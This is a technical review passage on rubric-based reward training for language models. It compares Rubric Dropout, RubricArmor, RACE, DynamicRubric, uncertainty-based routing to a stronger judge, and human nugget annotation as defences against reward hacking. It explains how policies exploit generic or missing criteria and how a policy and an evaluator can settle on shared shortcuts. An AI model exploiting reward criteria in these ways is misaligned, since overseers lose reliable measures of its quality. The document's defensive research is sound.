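In ordinary rubric training, the same criteria earn credit at every step. Many generated rubrics also share generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can gain on almost every query. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random share of each rubric's criteria when calculating the reward. It makes a new selection for each query at every step and always keeps at least three criteria. The judge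 still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

All the answers in a GRPO group have to be scored on the same selection of criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, answer A meets five of them, and answer B meets only three of those five. If the software picked three criteria separately for each answer, it might score B on exactly the three it meets and A on a set that includes the one it misses. B would get 1 and A would get 0.67, so the update would favor the worse answer. With a shared selection, A always scores at least as high as B.

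Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same proportion, so the average ranking stays the same, but some advantages vary more than others. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion therefore earns an unreliable reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It suggests that dropout will slow reward hacking but not stop it, because the shortcut still earns an advantage on average.

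The researchers trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the models on new tasks with different rubrics, using HealthBench-Hard for medicine and 368 ResearchQA questions for science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

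| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one dropout rate improved the score in every row. For the largest model, 50% dropout lowered the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected. That share fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, but only from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine.

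Dropout helped mainly by reducing the decline in scores late in training. Without dropout, the largest model's science score peaked at 67.5 and fell 21.5 points by step 600; with 50% dropout, it peaked at 69.8 and fell 16.4 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better model than running with dropout to step 600. The self-internalization gap could help developers find that peak, and dropout is more useful when they can't tell when to stop.

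Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. The noise that dropout adds is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the share of criteria dropped, so it is greatest at 50%. At higher rates, the remaining criteria may no longer cover everything that matters. In medicine, the largest model scored 28.7 at a rate of 20%, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%. These scores fit the explanation only roughly, since the model did slightly worse at 40% than at 20%. The researchers also ran each rate only once.

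Rubrics often include two criteria that reward the same thing in different words. If two criteria both reward a warning about hot weather, removing half the criteria at random removes both only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole. Across the six combinations of model size and subject, it raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did at the same rate.

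The researchers also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ most. It scored 27.0 in medicine, lower than no intervention. The researchers suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. They used a simplified version, but the result is a reason for caution about DR Tulu's evolving rubrics, which also favor criteria on which the current answers differ.

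### Attacking the criteria before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training begins, using a procedure they call RubricArmor:

1. A language model writes a rubric for the query.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion despite a serious flaw, and describes the flaw.
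3. A verifier checks that the answer passes. A quality judge that can't see the rubric checks that the flaw is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The software accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now fails and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

If a rubric on lawn care requires only "a herbicide", the attacker might recommend one that also kills grass. The repair model could then revise the rubric to require a herbicide that kills the weeds but not the grass. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

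The researchers first tested whether the rubrics could identify the better of two answers. Across nine sets of labelled pairs, accuracy was 77.1% with RubricArmor and 70.1% with rubrics written in one pass. Most of that gain disappeared when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer, with accuracy falling to 71.7%. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so longer rubrics don't explain the improvement.

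They then used each method's rubrics to train three models with GRPO on 2,000 real user queries. For comparison, they included TICK and RocketEval, which turn a query into a checklist, and ChasingTail, which refines criteria by looking for differences between good answers. The last three columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general chat benchmark.

| Source of the rubrics | Accuracy on pairs | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
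|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Written in one pass | 70.1% | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| TICK | 71.0% | 17.3% | 29.2% | 42.2% |
| RocketEval | 73.0% | 18.2% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| ChasingTail | 74.0% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

The most accurate rubrics produced the best model in all three columns, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks. But more accurate rubrics did not always produce better models. TICK's rubrics were more accurate than those written in one pass, yet they produced worse models in two of the three columns. RubricArmor also led the next-best method by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The benefit carried over to medical questions that the training had not covered. On HealthBench-Hard, models trained with RubricArmor had average scores 2.0 to 3.3 points higher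 than their untrained versions, a larger gain than with any of the other rubrics.

These runs were too short to show whether the rubrics would keep working in longer training. With 128 queries per step and three passes through the data, each run had only about 47 steps. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, scores didn't peak until step 200 or later. The final judge, GPT-4.1, was also closely related to GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the reward.

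RubricArmor needs several model calls per round, but it runs only once for each query, and more than half of the queries stop early. Its main weakness is that one model acts as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so it may leave gaps that it can't detect. For search answers, the quality judge would also need the retrieved pages to tell whether a claim was unsupported.

### Criteria that change with the policy

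The policy stops learning from a good rubric once every answer meets it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured this in a model that alternated on a fixed schedule between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics. At every check up to step 800, 27% to 32% of the test prompts had a group of answers that all got the same score. By step 1,000, the share had risen to 44%.

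The RACE method first checks whether the answers in such a group differ in wording and meaning. If they are nearly identical, it skips them. If the answers differ but their scores are nearly the same, RACE treats the rubric as the problem and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the rubric writer. It switches to training the rubric writer when many groups have uniformly high scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving. RACE did better than the strongest fixed schedule on all eight tasks, which included mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

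However, RACE rewards the rubric writer for widening the score gaps between the saved answers while keeping the old rubric's ranking. The old rubric had failed to distinguish those answers clearly, so its ranking may be close to arbitrary. If it scored the worse answer slightly higher, the rubric writer would learn to increase that answer's lead.

DynamicRubric, the method behind WeChat's AI search answers, uses outside data to reduce this risk. Its rubric writer earns a reward of v(1 − v) for each item, where v is the share of answers that meet it, so the reward is highest when half of them do. But if half the answers recommend spraying in hot weather and half warn against it, an item that credits the bad advice earns as much as one that credits the warning. A second reward, for correctly ranking answers whose order is already known, is meant to correct this.

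In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, the rubric writer was trained with two rewards, one based on known rankings and one for separating answers. Its average accuracy across six preference tests was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the known rankings, and 52.7% without the reward for separating answers. The known rankings therefore helped a little, but this comparison doesn't show whether they prevent drift over many rounds.

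Another experiment tested the effect of stale criteria directly. After one round of training, the researchers continued with either the old rubric writer or one updated on the new policy's answers. The updated writer led to larger improvements on all four benchmarks. The whole method used three times as many GPU hours as training without a judge model. Training with fixed rubrics used 2.5 times as many, not counting the compute needed to write them with a much larger model.

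Updating the criteria can also hide a new problem, because a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of this risk and calls for human preference data or rigorous adversarial testing to prevent it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues, however, that competition between the policy and the evaluator can provide a useful training signal even without outside supervision. The DynamicRubric researchers say that repeated training may amplify the blind spots of the rubric writer and the judge, and that their own checks don't replace large-scale human validation.

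A developer can't rule out drift by looking at the training scores, because a score of 0.8 at step 1,000 is based on different criteria than a score of 0.8 at step 100. Scoring both versions of the model on a fixed set of queries, using human-written criteria, would allow a fair comparison.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A small reward model is fast but often wrong about unfamiliar answers. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 6,766 pairs of answers that people had compared. For each new pair, the model predicts which answer is better and estimates how different the pair is from its training data. If the difference is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

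The table shows how often the combined system chose the wrong answer on two benchmarks. For comparison, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, most uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, most uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 12.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 9% to 11% | 10.8% | 12.5% | 28.4% | 30.0% |
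| 24% to 27% | 9.4% | 11.8% | 23.4% | 26.5% |
| 42% to 44% | 8.4% | 10.9% | 18.1% | 22.9% |
| All | 7.7% | 7.7% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 for sending them all, and the error rates were within 0.7 points of each other. On RM-Bench, the time saved was similar (47%), but the error rate was 6.2 points higher than with DeepSeek-R1 alone. The time saved is therefore more useful when the small model is already fairly good.

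The benefit to a trained policy was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard. Its win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Sending DeepSeek-R1 a similar share of pairs chosen at random gave 28.5%. They didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it's unclear how much of the stronger judge's benefit remained when it judged only the uncertain ones.

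The method depends on a good measure of uncertainty. A small gap between two scores doesn't necessarily mean the judge is uncertain, because the answers may be equally good. Landesberg found that choosing cases by the gap captured only 5% of the gain from ideal choices. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval and choosing the cases with the widest intervals captured 26%. Scoring the same answer several times and looking for disagreement worked about as well.

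A stronger judge also can't correct mistakes that the reward model makes confidently. If the human labels taught the reward model to prefer long answers, it may confidently favour them on familiar queries. The method should help more when a policy starts writing answers unlike any in the training data, which Gao and colleagues thought was the main cause of overoptimisation. But Xu and colleagues trained for only one pass through the prompts and didn't track whether quality rose and then fell.

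### Letting people decide what matters

Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people instead. But a person can help with every answer to a query, rather than just one pair, by writing a good set of nuggets to judge the answers against.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a prototype tool for recording what an expert thinks an answer should contain. The expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or takes notes. The expert marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or avoid. A language model turns the notes into standard questions only after the expert has done this. In one example, an expert reading about avocado farming noted "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity", and the model turned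 this into a question about how growing demand had contributed to crime in Mexico.

Before saving a nugget, the expert can see which passages the judge would match to it and change the wording if it is too narrow or too broad. The judge then checks all the answers against the finished set of nuggets.

The order of the steps matters because people tend to accept a model's suggestion if they see it first, as the TREC assessors may have done with GPT-4o's labels. The "avoid" category also lets experts penalize bad advice, which rubrics rarely do when they consist almost entirely of criteria for what an answer should include.

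Dietz does not report how accurate the tool is or how much time it saves. The best evidence for this division of labor comes from *RubricBench* and the TREC 2025 RAG Track, where automatic judging worked best with criteria that people had written or edited.

The tool could still introduce errors. Experts who start from existing answers may overlook a fact that every system missed. Because they can also see how their nuggets affect the ranking of systems, they may adjust the nuggets until the ranking matches their first impression. People can't write nuggets for every training query, so the tool is more practical for a smaller reference evaluation kept out of training.

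### Matching safeguards to failures

In this table, an experiment counts as a test on search answers only if the answers came from retrieved sources. The last column lists who or what judged the result.

| Failure | Safeguard | Tested on search answers? | Who checked the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge error | Calibration on human labels, with a gated reward | Yes, at RedNote | Experts and live users, for the whole system |
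| Judge error | Rubric Dropout | No | Only other models |
| Judge error | Stopping by the self-internalization gap | No | Only other models |
| Judge error | Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge | No | Only other models for the trained policy |
| Missing criteria | RubricArmor | No | Only other models for the trained policies |
| Missing criteria | Human-written or human-edited nuggets | Yes, in evaluation but not in training | People, at TREC; the new tool has no reported results |
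| Stale criteria | DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | Yes | Mostly other models |
| Stale criteria | DynamicRubric | Yes, at WeChat | Live users, through their behavior; other models on benchmarks |
| Stale criteria | RACE | No | Benchmarks, with no human review of the answers |
| Circular evaluation | Judges reserved for evaluation | Yes, on TREC reports | People, with mixed results |
| Circular evaluation | Blind evaluation | In use at TREC | No measured benefit yet |
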